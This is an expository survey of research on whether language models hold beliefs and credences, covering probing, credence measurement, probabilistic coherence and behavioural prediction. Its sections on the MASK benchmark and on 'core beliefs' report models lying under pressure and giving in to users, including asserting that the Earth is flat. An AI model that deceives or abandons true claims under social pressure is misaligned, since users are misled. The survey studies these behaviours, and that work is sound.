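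Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. A system's internal states should carry information about the world and help cause what the system does. Reasoning with these states should follow familiar patterns, and their structure should mirror the structure of what they represent. Some process of selection should also have given them their capacity to carry information, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is that process for language models.

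Much of the case for the first two conditions comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, which shows that the activations carry information about the board, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers reports that when researchers changed the activations for a black tile on square e4 to those for a white tile, the model's subsequent moves were more appropriate to a white tile.

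The second part of the test is harder to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein think it depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of models in game environments suggestive but not decisive. They conclude that there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that it remains an open question whether models have beliefs and desires about it.

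Othello-GPT illustrates why they require both parts. It tracks the board well enough to produce legal moves, but it could do that without planning to win. A system would give better evidence of action if it pursued the same result under different instructions and found a new route when someone blocked the first. If a model's apparent goal disappeared when someone slightly reworded the rules of a game, that would count against attributing the goal to the model, and so against attributing the beliefs that were supposed to serve it.

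### Four standards for an internal marker

Economists have a neat way to find out how confident a person is in a claim p. They ask her to announce a credence x, and then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if p is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is c, her expected payment is:

c[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − c)(1 − x²) = 1 − c(1 − c) − (x − c)²

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is smallest when x = c. So a person who wants as much money as possible should announce her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

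They also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal beliefs by itself, since models did not plan far ahead or act on the physical world. That is less true now that companies connect models to email, search engines and programming tools. But researchers can still examine a model's activations much more easily than a person's neurons, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose to use this access. They look for an internal marker of truth and set four standards for it, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

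Accuracy requires the marker to be right about sentences whose truth is well established and which the model should be in a position to know. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would explain little of it. Interpreters of an unknown human language likewise start by assuming that speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. But a marker for "true and easy to verify online" could also be right about every test sentence, because testers have to choose facts they can verify.

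Coherence requires the marker to follow logic and probability, at least approximately. If it gives "Paris is in France" a high value, it should give the negation a low one. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Coherence should also hold for compound sentences. Testers can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. A perfectly coherent marker can still fail to track the truth. For example, it could track what would be true in a world just like ours except that the capital of France is Lyon.

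Uniformity requires that one method of reading the marker work across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants. A marker for whether a sentence contains the word "not" might meet this standard, though it has nothing to do with belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, since researchers want to read a model's beliefs in areas where they don't know the answers. They concede that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. The same is presumably true of people, since we credit them with beliefs without knowing whether their brains store them in one format.

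Use requires the model to employ the marker as a belief when it determines its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence of use. But many states that affect the output aren't beliefs. If researchers changed the model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are" as the next word. To exclude such cases, researchers need to know what role a belief plays in the whole computation, which nobody knows in detail. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would output opposite sentences.

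The standards are more useful together because each excludes some false candidates that meet another. The marker for the world with a different French capital is coherent but inaccurate. The marker for "not" is uniform but inaccurate, and the marker for plural nouns affects the output but has no coherent relation to the truth of whole sentences. Even the marker for verifiable truths is incoherent about the number of stars, since it would reject both "even" and "odd" because neither is easy to verify. Researchers have found that probes that meet one standard on a set of test sentences can fail when the set includes negations.

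A state that is not a belief could still pass all four tests. For example, a model might have a state that marks what well-informed people would say. It would be accurate on settled facts and largely coherent and uniform across subjects, and a model trained on human writing would have many uses for it. To distinguish it from belief, a tester would need cases where informed opinion is wrong and the model has evidence of this. This problem would probably not trouble Herrmann and Levinstein, who aim to identify states that are useful to treat as beliefs. They think that if models turn out to have no such states, attributing beliefs to models would not be very useful.

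### Which proposition, and which attitude?

Even if we know exactly what an internal state represents, we may not know how the system uses it. Chalmers distinguishes two problems. The first is to identify the proposition. A list of active concepts is not enough for this, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". The second is to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, which might be a belief, a goal, a credence or a supposition.

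He challenges researchers to build a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square would win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of propositions without the labels "goal" and "judgement" would not distinguish what the program wants from what it expects.

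Chalmers finds that current methods leave this problem largely unsolved:

- In causal tracing, researchers corrupt a model's activations and find out which ones they must restore to recover an output such as "Paris". They describe the results as locating a belief or a piece of knowledge, and the method does not yet apply to goals or probabilities.
- Researchers train probes on the truth or falsity of sentences. Doing the same for goals would require independent information about which goals the system has.
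- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features. One such feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Anthropic's model Claude talk about the bridge obsessively, but this does not tell us what Claude believed about the bridge.
- A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, can state attitudes in words, such as "my goal is". However, it often misdescribes the process that produced the answer and leaves much of it out.

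The way a state combines with others to produce behaviour would reveal whether it is a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers appeals to the principle that a system desires p, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring p about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a household robot represents "the back door is locked". If this is a belief, the robot will use the front door. If it is a goal, the robot will go and lock the back door. If it is only a supposition, the robot may work out how someone could get in, but it will not switch to the front door or go to lock the back one.

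### Whether internal evidence can do without behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes can't distinguish belief even from closely related states. Their main example comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who observed that people often rely on a claim in deciding what to do without believing it. Bratman calls this "acceptance", but that word has had a broader meaning so far, so "working assumption" is clearer here.

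A programming agent that is about to delete some files might treat the backup as having failed because a mistake would be serious, even though unclear log messages suggest that the backup probably succeeded. Friedman and Duede point out that a working assumption, like a belief, affects the output, can occur in any subject area and has to cohere with other states to some extent. A state could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and be either one. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances, since a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas a working assumption varies with the stakes. If the agent deletes the files without hesitation when they are worthless, it was only assuming that the backup had failed.

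Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with how a system behaves across many kinds of conversation. They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone, and that researchers have to observe birds flying before they can work out what feathers contribute.

This is a good argument against relying on a probe reading from a single setting, but a weaker one against internal evidence in general. Researchers could record the agent's marker for "the backup failed" while they changed the value of the files and kept the log messages the same, then change the messages and keep the value the same. If the marker changed with the value of the files, it would look like a working assumption, and the researchers could learn this without observing what the agent did with the files. They would first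 need behavioural evidence that the marker guides the agent's decisions. They could then use the marker in new cases, much as doctors use a blood test after checking it against the course of a disease. Friedman and Duede leave room for this, since they direct their criticism at existing techniques and describe designing a suitable dataset as a research task in itself.

Behavioural evidence has a similar gap, because an interpreter can often preserve an attribution of belief by changing the desires that go with it. An agent that keeps the original files may believe that the backup failed, or it may believe that the backup worked and want a second copy anyway. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by weakening the agent's marker for "the backup failed". If the agent then deletes the files, it is less plausible that it kept them because it wanted a second copy. Herrmann and Levinstein's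 standard of use already relies on experiments of this kind, so their disagreement with Friedman and Duede is mostly about how many contexts to test and where to start.

### Objections that models only predict or only perform

Some critics think this effort is misplaced. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think. The earlier reply to such remarks was that a training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) addresses a different version of the objection, that a complete mechanical account of a model would make talk of its beliefs redundant.

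Shevlin thinks this is too quick, and cites the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. We can describe a system by what it computes and why, by the procedure it follows, or by the hardware that runs it, and a description at one level doesn't normally make the others unnecessary. Suppose a model gives the same wrong year for a battle in an essay, a quiz and a timeline. We could predict each output separately by calculating it from the weights. If we attribute one false belief to the model, we can identify what the three mistakes have in common, and predict that the model will also get the general's age at the battle wrong. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but thinks it can miss such generalisations and leave out the system's reasons.

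How far this answers the critics depends on the theory of belief. Shevlin treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, which apply to systems largely regardless of how they work inside. Interpretationists can agree, so they would not deny that a model has beliefs just because its mechanism is unfamiliar. Representationalists think some mechanisms would rule out belief. A model that answered every question by retrieving a memorised sentence, for example, would have none of the states they require. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the charge of memorisation by noting that Othello has far too many possible games for Othello-GPT to have memorised all the legal positions. A critic who wants to show that a model "only" predicts tokens therefore needs to identify a state or ability that belief requires and the prediction process lacks.

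Other critics say that models merely play characters, so attributing a belief to a chatbot is like attributing one to Hamlet. Shevlin objects that companies design chatbots to seem human and many users attribute mental states to them literally, so it is hard to maintain the detached attitude that people take to fiction. The comparison also seems incomplete to Shevlin, since playing a role normally requires someone who plays it.

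The first problem concerns the users and leaves open whether their attributions are true. The second is more interesting, but a critic can answer it by dropping the analogy with actors. Congdon instead treats a model as a simulator of text, which need not pretend to be anything, just as a weather simulation produces storms without anyone pretending to be a storm. This view still leaves the question of acceptance open. To simulate a competent physician, a model has to get medical facts right, and it may do so by tracking which medical claims are true. Experiments that assign roles to a model can test whether it still tracks the truth when its character is wrong.

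Shevlin suggests treating models as minimal cognitive agents, which have belief-like states to a limited degree and along several dimensions. A model might then score highly on using a claim in inference but poorly on keeping to it under pressure. This avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, but researchers would still have to decide which dimensions matter for a given purpose. Someone who relies on a model to check drug interactions may care mostly about accuracy and stability, while someone who accuses it of lying needs to know what it believed when it answered.

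### Who holds the belief

All of these theories refer to "the system", which could mean several things for a chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein ask about representation mainly in the model and about action mainly in the chatbot built on it. If belief requires both representation and action, they have to explain how the model's representations and the chatbot's actions belong to a single believer.

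Congdon explains that Chalmers rules out the weights because they are only numbers and do nothing until hardware runs them. Chalmers prefers the conversational thread, a series of separate runs that each receive the conversation's history from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this virtual entity to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is real and lasts from page to page even if no single machine stores it throughout.

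The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that a thread is a persisting partner in conversation. He associates the proposal with Derek Parfit's approach to personal identity, in which psychological continuity matters more than bodily continuity. Congdon accepts the idea of a thread but doubts that it has much unity. He suggests that software could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent, though he has not tried it. The shopping cart shows that a virtual object can persist, but a cart only preserves a list of goods. To hold beliefs, a thread must also carry dispositions from one step to the next, and alternating between models would test whether it does. The result would support Chalmers if the same claims still led to the same conclusions in the mixed conversation, but not if the text merely stayed fluent.

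A persona may not last as long as the thread it appears in. Congdon considers a user who suddenly orders a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues, but the helpful assistant has disappeared. If the thread is the believer, it may still believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no occasion to show it, like a person asleep. If the assistant persona is the believer, it is less clear that a believer remains.

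These choices affect what the evidence shows, because two contradictory statements count against a believer only if that believer is responsible for both. The table applies three possible answers to four cases, on the assumption that the assistant is one persona across all its conversations.

| Case | The weights believe | The conversation believes | The persona believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives opposite answers in two conversations | Inconsistency | Disagreement between two believers | Inconsistency |
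| In one conversation, the assistant says that the Earth orbits the Sun, then denies it as Aristotle | Inconsistency, unless one answer is a performance | Inconsistency, unless one answer is a performance | Disagreement between two believers |
| In one conversation, the assistant reverses its answer with no new information | Inconsistency | Inconsistency | Inconsistency |
| In one conversation, the assistant reverses its answer after reading a relevant document | No inconsistency | Change of mind | Change of mind |

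The last case is odd if the weights are the believer, because they don't change during a conversation and so can't change their mind. Probability theory offers a way to make sense of it. On the standard account, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who starts with credences P₀ and learns E should adopt new credences P₁, where:

P₁(p) = P₀(p | E)

The right-hand side is the credence in p given E, and a believer can have it before learning E. For example, a model could have a credence of 0.2 that a shop opens on Sundays, and a credence of 0.95 that it does, given a notice on the door saying so. Its answers before and after reading the notice would differ, but both would come from the same set of credences. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to require some stability of belief within a single conversation, but they hesitate to require it across training, when the weights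 change.

A similar ambiguity affects experiments that repeat a question. Suppose a researcher asks the same question in 100 new conversations and the model answers "yes" in 70 of them. If beliefs belong to the weights, the split may indicate that the model is unsure. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the same data could reflect a confident "yes" in 70 conversations and a confident "no" in the other 30. To distinguish these cases, the researcher would have to continue each conversation and check whether the model acts on the answer it gave there.

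A commenter on the Substack newsletter pauldfr thinks much of the talk about personas and role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model. The commenter would instead assign beliefs to agents that correspond roughly to conversations. This removes many apparent contradictions, but it also makes consistency easier to achieve. A conversation of one question and one answer can hardly contradict itself, so its consistency is almost no evidence of whether the agent believes what it says.

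## Evidence from answers and decisions on factual questions

A single answer reveals little about what a model believes, so researchers look for patterns across many of the model's outputs. Factual questions suit this work because researchers can usually check the answers. Many of these researchers want to measure credences, since a model could answer "yes" whether its credence was 0.55 or 0.99.

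### Three ways to read a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways to estimate a model's credence in a claim p:

- ask the model how confident it is that p, and take the number it outputs;
- ask whether p is true in many separate conversations, and take the share of answers that affirm it;
- ask once whether p is true, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token.

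These methods can give very different results for the same question. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model how confident it is that Lake Victoria is larger than Lake Huron, and it outputs "90%". She then asks, "Is Lake Victoria larger than Lake Huron?" The table shows the probability of each possible first token, and how 100 sampled answers would turn out if they matched those probabilities exactly.

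| First token | Probability | Answers favouring Lake Victoria | Answers favouring Lake Huron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.48 | 48 | 0 |
| yes | 0.06 | 6 | 0 |
| Probably | 0.12 | 12 | 0 |
| No | 0.12 | 0 | 12 |
| Lake | 0.22 | 6 | 16 |

The model chooses Lake Victoria in 72 of the 100 answers. The researcher therefore has three estimates of its confidence in Lake Victoria, which are 90% from the stated number, 72% from repeated sampling and 48% from the probability of "Yes". If she had only the last estimate, she would think the model leaned slightly towards Lake Huron.

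Keeling and Street call the rule behind the 48% figure the simple bridge principle. They reject it because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim just as well as "Yes" does. Adding up all the affirmative tokens gives 0.54 in this example. But the negative tokens add up to only 0.12, so a third of the probability is on neither side. A further repair is to ignore everything except affirmations and denials:

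credence in p = P(affirmative) / [P(affirmative) + P(negative)] = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) ≈ 0.82

The other tokens are ignored because a stray word such as "triangle" expresses no attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street object that "Probably" does express one. But it is hard to see how to include it, because that would mean combining the degree of confidence the word conveys with the word's own probability.

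The researcher could avoid some of this trouble by telling the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", but she would still have to choose a wording. Models assign different probabilities to "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Keeling and Street see no good reason to treat either wording as the one that reveals the model's credence.

Repeated sampling has a different weakness, which is that the results depend on settings the user chooses. The model computes a score xₖ for each token, and a setting called the temperature, T, affects how these scores become probabilities:

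pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" is 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. Another common setting, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, "No" would never appear.

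Changing these settings presumably doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the typical value in training, and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence. There is also reason to expect a mismatch, because someone who is 72% sure that Lake Victoria is the larger of two lakes should give that answer, her best guess, every time she has to choose.

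Stated numbers avoid the problem of interpreting "Probably", but they vary from run to run because of sampling. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence, but they find it plausible that many reports clustered around one value could.

### Whether models have credences to measure

Keeling and Street base what they call their epistemic claim on these problems. They say that even if models have credences, the credences researchers attribute to them may generally be wrong, because the techniques may not track the real ones. They also make a semantic claim about what researchers mean and a metaphysical claim about whether models have credences at all.

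The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They attribute confidence in claims about films and history, not just claims about which token comes next, which suggests they aren't using "confidence" as shorthand for the probability of a token. One objection is that they may only want useful numbers, whether or not the numbers match anything in the model. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to attach calibrated probabilities to its answers, so that 80% of the claims it labels "80%" are true. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and worry that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence is distinct from the probabilities it states.

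More recent papers use "belief" in both ways. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats a model's probabilities for the next output as direct access to its internal beliefs, the step that Keeling and Street question. But *BASIL* (2025), which studies models' tendency to agree with users, defines beliefs as the probability estimates a model gives when asked, and assumes nothing about internal states. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions like this.

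Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. By "credences" they mean real mental states that help cause behaviour. Many economists instead use the word for numbers that summarise an agent's choices. Keeling and Street set that sense aside because researchers usually support their claims about models' credences with confidence reports and answer frequencies, not with choices.

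Keeling and Street's best argument that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences might explain some of what models can do. A model can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this. Probes that predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true show that the activations contain information about truth, but Keeling and Street note that a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with truth. A model could also represent claims as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

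### Coherence across answers

If a model's numbers are credences, they should at least roughly obey the laws of probability. When someone's credences break these laws, a bettor can exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets on which that person loses money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, when exactly one of the two will happen. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay $1.10 for two tickets, one worth $1 if A happens and the other worth $1 if B happens, and she is certain to get back only $1.

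Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and checked their answers against three rules:

- The probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must add up to 1.
- A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability.

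When each question was asked in a separate chat, the models' answers allowed Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the related questions in a single chat lowered the rate to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. These results suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across separate chats.

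The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Even credences of 0.61 and 0.40 are open to a Dutch book, so small random differences between chats could cause many violations even if all the answers came from one underlying estimate. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the size of the violations with the variation between repeated answers to the same question. The good results within a single chat are also easy to overrate, because once a model's answer of 0.6 for A is in the chat, the model can calculate that B should get 0.4, whatever it would have output if the question about B had come first.

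Requiring perfect coherence would also be too strict. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent with probability theory. Smolin and Wilder add that people's credences are incoherent too. Incoherence therefore seems better evidence against precise credences than against beliefs in general.

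Researchers have also tested how models update their credences on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues used 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They asked the model how well each answer fitted each animal and calculated from these estimates what its credences should be. They then compared these with the credences the model gave when it considered the whole game at once. The two diverged after only a few questions when the model didn't reason in writing, but Gemma 4 31B's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it did.

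In another test, Filbry and colleagues gave models all the probabilities they needed to classify invented proteins, and models that reasoned first got almost exactly the right answers. This test is less relevant to belief than the game of 20 Questions, because it tests whether a model can calculate with numbers it was given rather than whether its own estimates are consistent with each other.

Departures from Bayes' rule may not be mistakes. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways for models to take in evidence. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned heuristic, which often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. If so, the heuristic may draw on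 information that the models' explicit probabilities leave out, and those probabilities would be an incomplete guide to what the models believe.

### Whether beliefs survive pressure

A belief should also survive an argument that gives no reason to abandon it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs so central that giving them up would force changes to many others. They chose five claims: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Apollo landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They consider the Madrid claim the least central.

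In each conversation, Sokol and colleagues asserted the opposite of one claim, let the model correct them, and then pressured it for up to 20 turns. In some prompts, they argued that the model was only repeating training data it could not check. In others, they asked it to trust the user as a friend, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its habits of argument. They never offered evidence about the claim itself. They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted it was less than certain.

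All 16 models capitulated in some conversations. The eight models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough for all of them. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, output "The Earth is flat" after a user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. The other eight were successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted appeals to trust but capitulated to sceptical arguments. The most resistant capitulated only after the researchers described their own rhetorical moves.

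Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat these claims as core beliefs under the conditions of the test. They say the models kept a claim as long as they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they ran out of rebuttals. Someone with a core belief could admit that she can't answer an argument and still keep the belief, but none of the models did this when they capitulated.

The study shows that capitulation is possible but not how common it is, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a capitulation if it happened in any of the five. Their published results also don't separate endorsing a falsehood from the much smaller change of suspending judgement. They didn't test people with the same conversations, so the study can't show that people would do better.

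It is also unclear whether the models changed their minds or just complied. Some prompts told the model to state the falsehood plainly and without caveats, so a model might have stated it only to follow the instruction. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were explicitly hypothetical, but acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. In one case, GPT-4o gave in and went on to describe a sun that circled overhead like a lamp, but it might have written the same thing if the user had asked it to suppose that the Earth was flat.

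An unrelated task later in the conversation would be a better test. For example, the user could ask for the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the model planned a route across the southern Pacific that makes sense only on a globe, it would still be relying on the claim it had denied. If it planned a route that fit a flat Earth, that would be stronger evidence that the conversation had changed what it accepted.

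### Belief as a baseline for lying

To tell whether a model is lying, a researcher needs evidence of its beliefs that is separate from the suspected lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing is pressuring it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. They also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. They then use a second language model to classify the position each answer takes. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show that the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief and don't count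 its pressured answer as a lie. If the neutral answers agree but the pressured answer contradicts them, they count it as a lie.

This definition separates honesty from accuracy. A model that consistently gives the wrong date for a treaty when nobody is pressuring it has a false belief, so repeating that date under pressure is honest. Ren and colleagues found that models developed with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. Among the models they tested in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. They also compared the automated procedure with human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement.

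They report that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and take this as support for treating models as having beliefs. But a few consistent answers are fairly weak evidence, since a model could give them just because people usually answer consistently. The answers could still be a useful baseline for noticing when a model changes its answer under pressure.

Asking more questions about related facts can help distinguish a structured belief from a memorised answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) estimates whether a model has a structured belief by checking whether it gets a fact and several neighbouring facts right. Suppose a model with a structured belief gets each neighbouring question right 90% of the time, while a model that has memorised only the central fact gets each one right 50% of the time. If the answers are independent, the model with the structured belief is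 about 19 times as likely to get five neighbouring questions right (0.9⁵ / 0.5⁵). In practice, researchers can't observe the exact probabilities, and a model that had memorised each neighbouring fact separately would also pass.

When a model that normally gives the right answer outputs a falsehood under pressure, Ren and colleagues say it still has its original belief and is lying, while Sokol and colleagues say it has withdrawn its commitment. Researchers could investigate which interpretation is right by removing the pressure and asking again in the same conversation.

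Ren and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o. After it answered the pressure prompts, they sent a follow-up meant to take it out of any role it was playing and asked whether it had been honest. Its replies matched the researchers' labels of "honest" and "lie" in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that pressure often changes a model's output without changing its belief, at least over short exchanges. However, the follow-up might also prompt a model to confess even if it had not lied. The result may not apply to the conversations of Sokol and colleagues, which were much longer and gave the model arguments for giving up its claim.

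### Predicting decisions from one number

A model's beliefs should guide its decisions as well as its answers. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, z, could predict both. They treat z as the model's latent belief, a credence that an observer infers from the model's outputs.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. One question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Another was whether a particular player was a werewolf in the game of Werewolf, where players try to work out who the secret werewolves are. The third was whether people in one condition of a social science experiment had a higher average outcome than people in another.

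For every case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs. These were a numerical probability, two ratings of likelihood on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 came with instructions about when to act, which took three forms:

- a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third;
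- a pair of costs, such as missing a sick patient being twice as bad as screening a healthy one;
- a bet, such as winning two points if the patient has the disease and losing one point otherwise.

These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. A bet that wins r points or loses one has an expected gain of zr − (1 − z), which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, the threshold is one third. Smolin and Wilder also used values of r that gave thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

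To connect z with decisions, they use the logit function, logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)], which is the logarithm of the odds. Their main analysis fits a separate curve for each decision j:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model acts, for instance by recommending screening. The slope βⱼ must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode almost any behaviour and z would have little to do with belief. The analysis also assumes that the model's stated probabilities vary around z.

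Smolin and Wilder fitted these curves on one set of cases and tested them on new ones. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions, or did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which for screening decisions, for example, is the chance that the prediction ranks a patient the model recommends screening above one it doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower.

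Adding a second latent number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For capable models, z also captured nearly all the relevant information behind the decisions, because once Smolin and Wilder knew z, the model's decision added little information about whether the patient was really ill.

These results bear on Keeling and Street's doubts about stated numbers. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other outputs. A stated number can therefore be a good guide to behaviour even though it comes from random sampling. For weaker models, the stated probability was much less informative.

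### New framings and domains

In the main analysis, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how a model responded to each kind of decision in other cases. A harder test is to predict how it will respond to a kind of instruction that played no part in fitting the curves. For this, they used one formula for all 12 decisions with instructions:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The threshold τ comes from the instructions. If α is 0, the model is equally likely to act or not when z equals τ, and a positive α makes it more likely to act. The slope β determines how sharply its behaviour changes around the threshold.

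For example, let α = 0, β = 4 and z = 0.6, so the odds corresponding to z are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A threshold of one third corresponds to odds of 0.5, so the odds that the model acts are (1.5/0.5)⁴ = 81, a probability of about 0.99. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, so the odds that the model acts are (1.5/4)⁴ ≈ 0.02, a probability of also about 0.02. If β were 1, the two probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.27, and the model would follow its instructions much less reliably. The threshold of 0.8 is only for illustration, since Smolin and Wilder used none above one third.

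They fitted this formula to decisions under two of the three forms of instruction and used it to predict decisions under the third. They did the same with domains, for example using kidney disease and Werewolf to predict decisions about experiments, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly less accurate than in the main analysis.

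Weaker models also acted at different values of z when the same choice came in different forms. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, as a person who dislikes gambling would. The chance that they acted still rose with z, so this doesn't show that they lacked a belief. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that aren't directly in the form of probabilities. The strongest model in their comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the instructed thresholds.

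### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether z is a property of a model in general or of a particular run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

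The same was true of decisions. A value of z inferred from outputs that followed one piece of reasoning generally predicted other outputs that followed the same reasoning better than outputs that followed different reasoning, though it had some success with those too. Runs of the same model seem to start with similar beliefs, which can then diverge as the model reasons.

### What the predictions leave open

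If interpretationism is right, these results directly support attributing beliefs to capable models, because they show that such attributions predict behaviour, including kinds of behaviour the observer hasn't seen before. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

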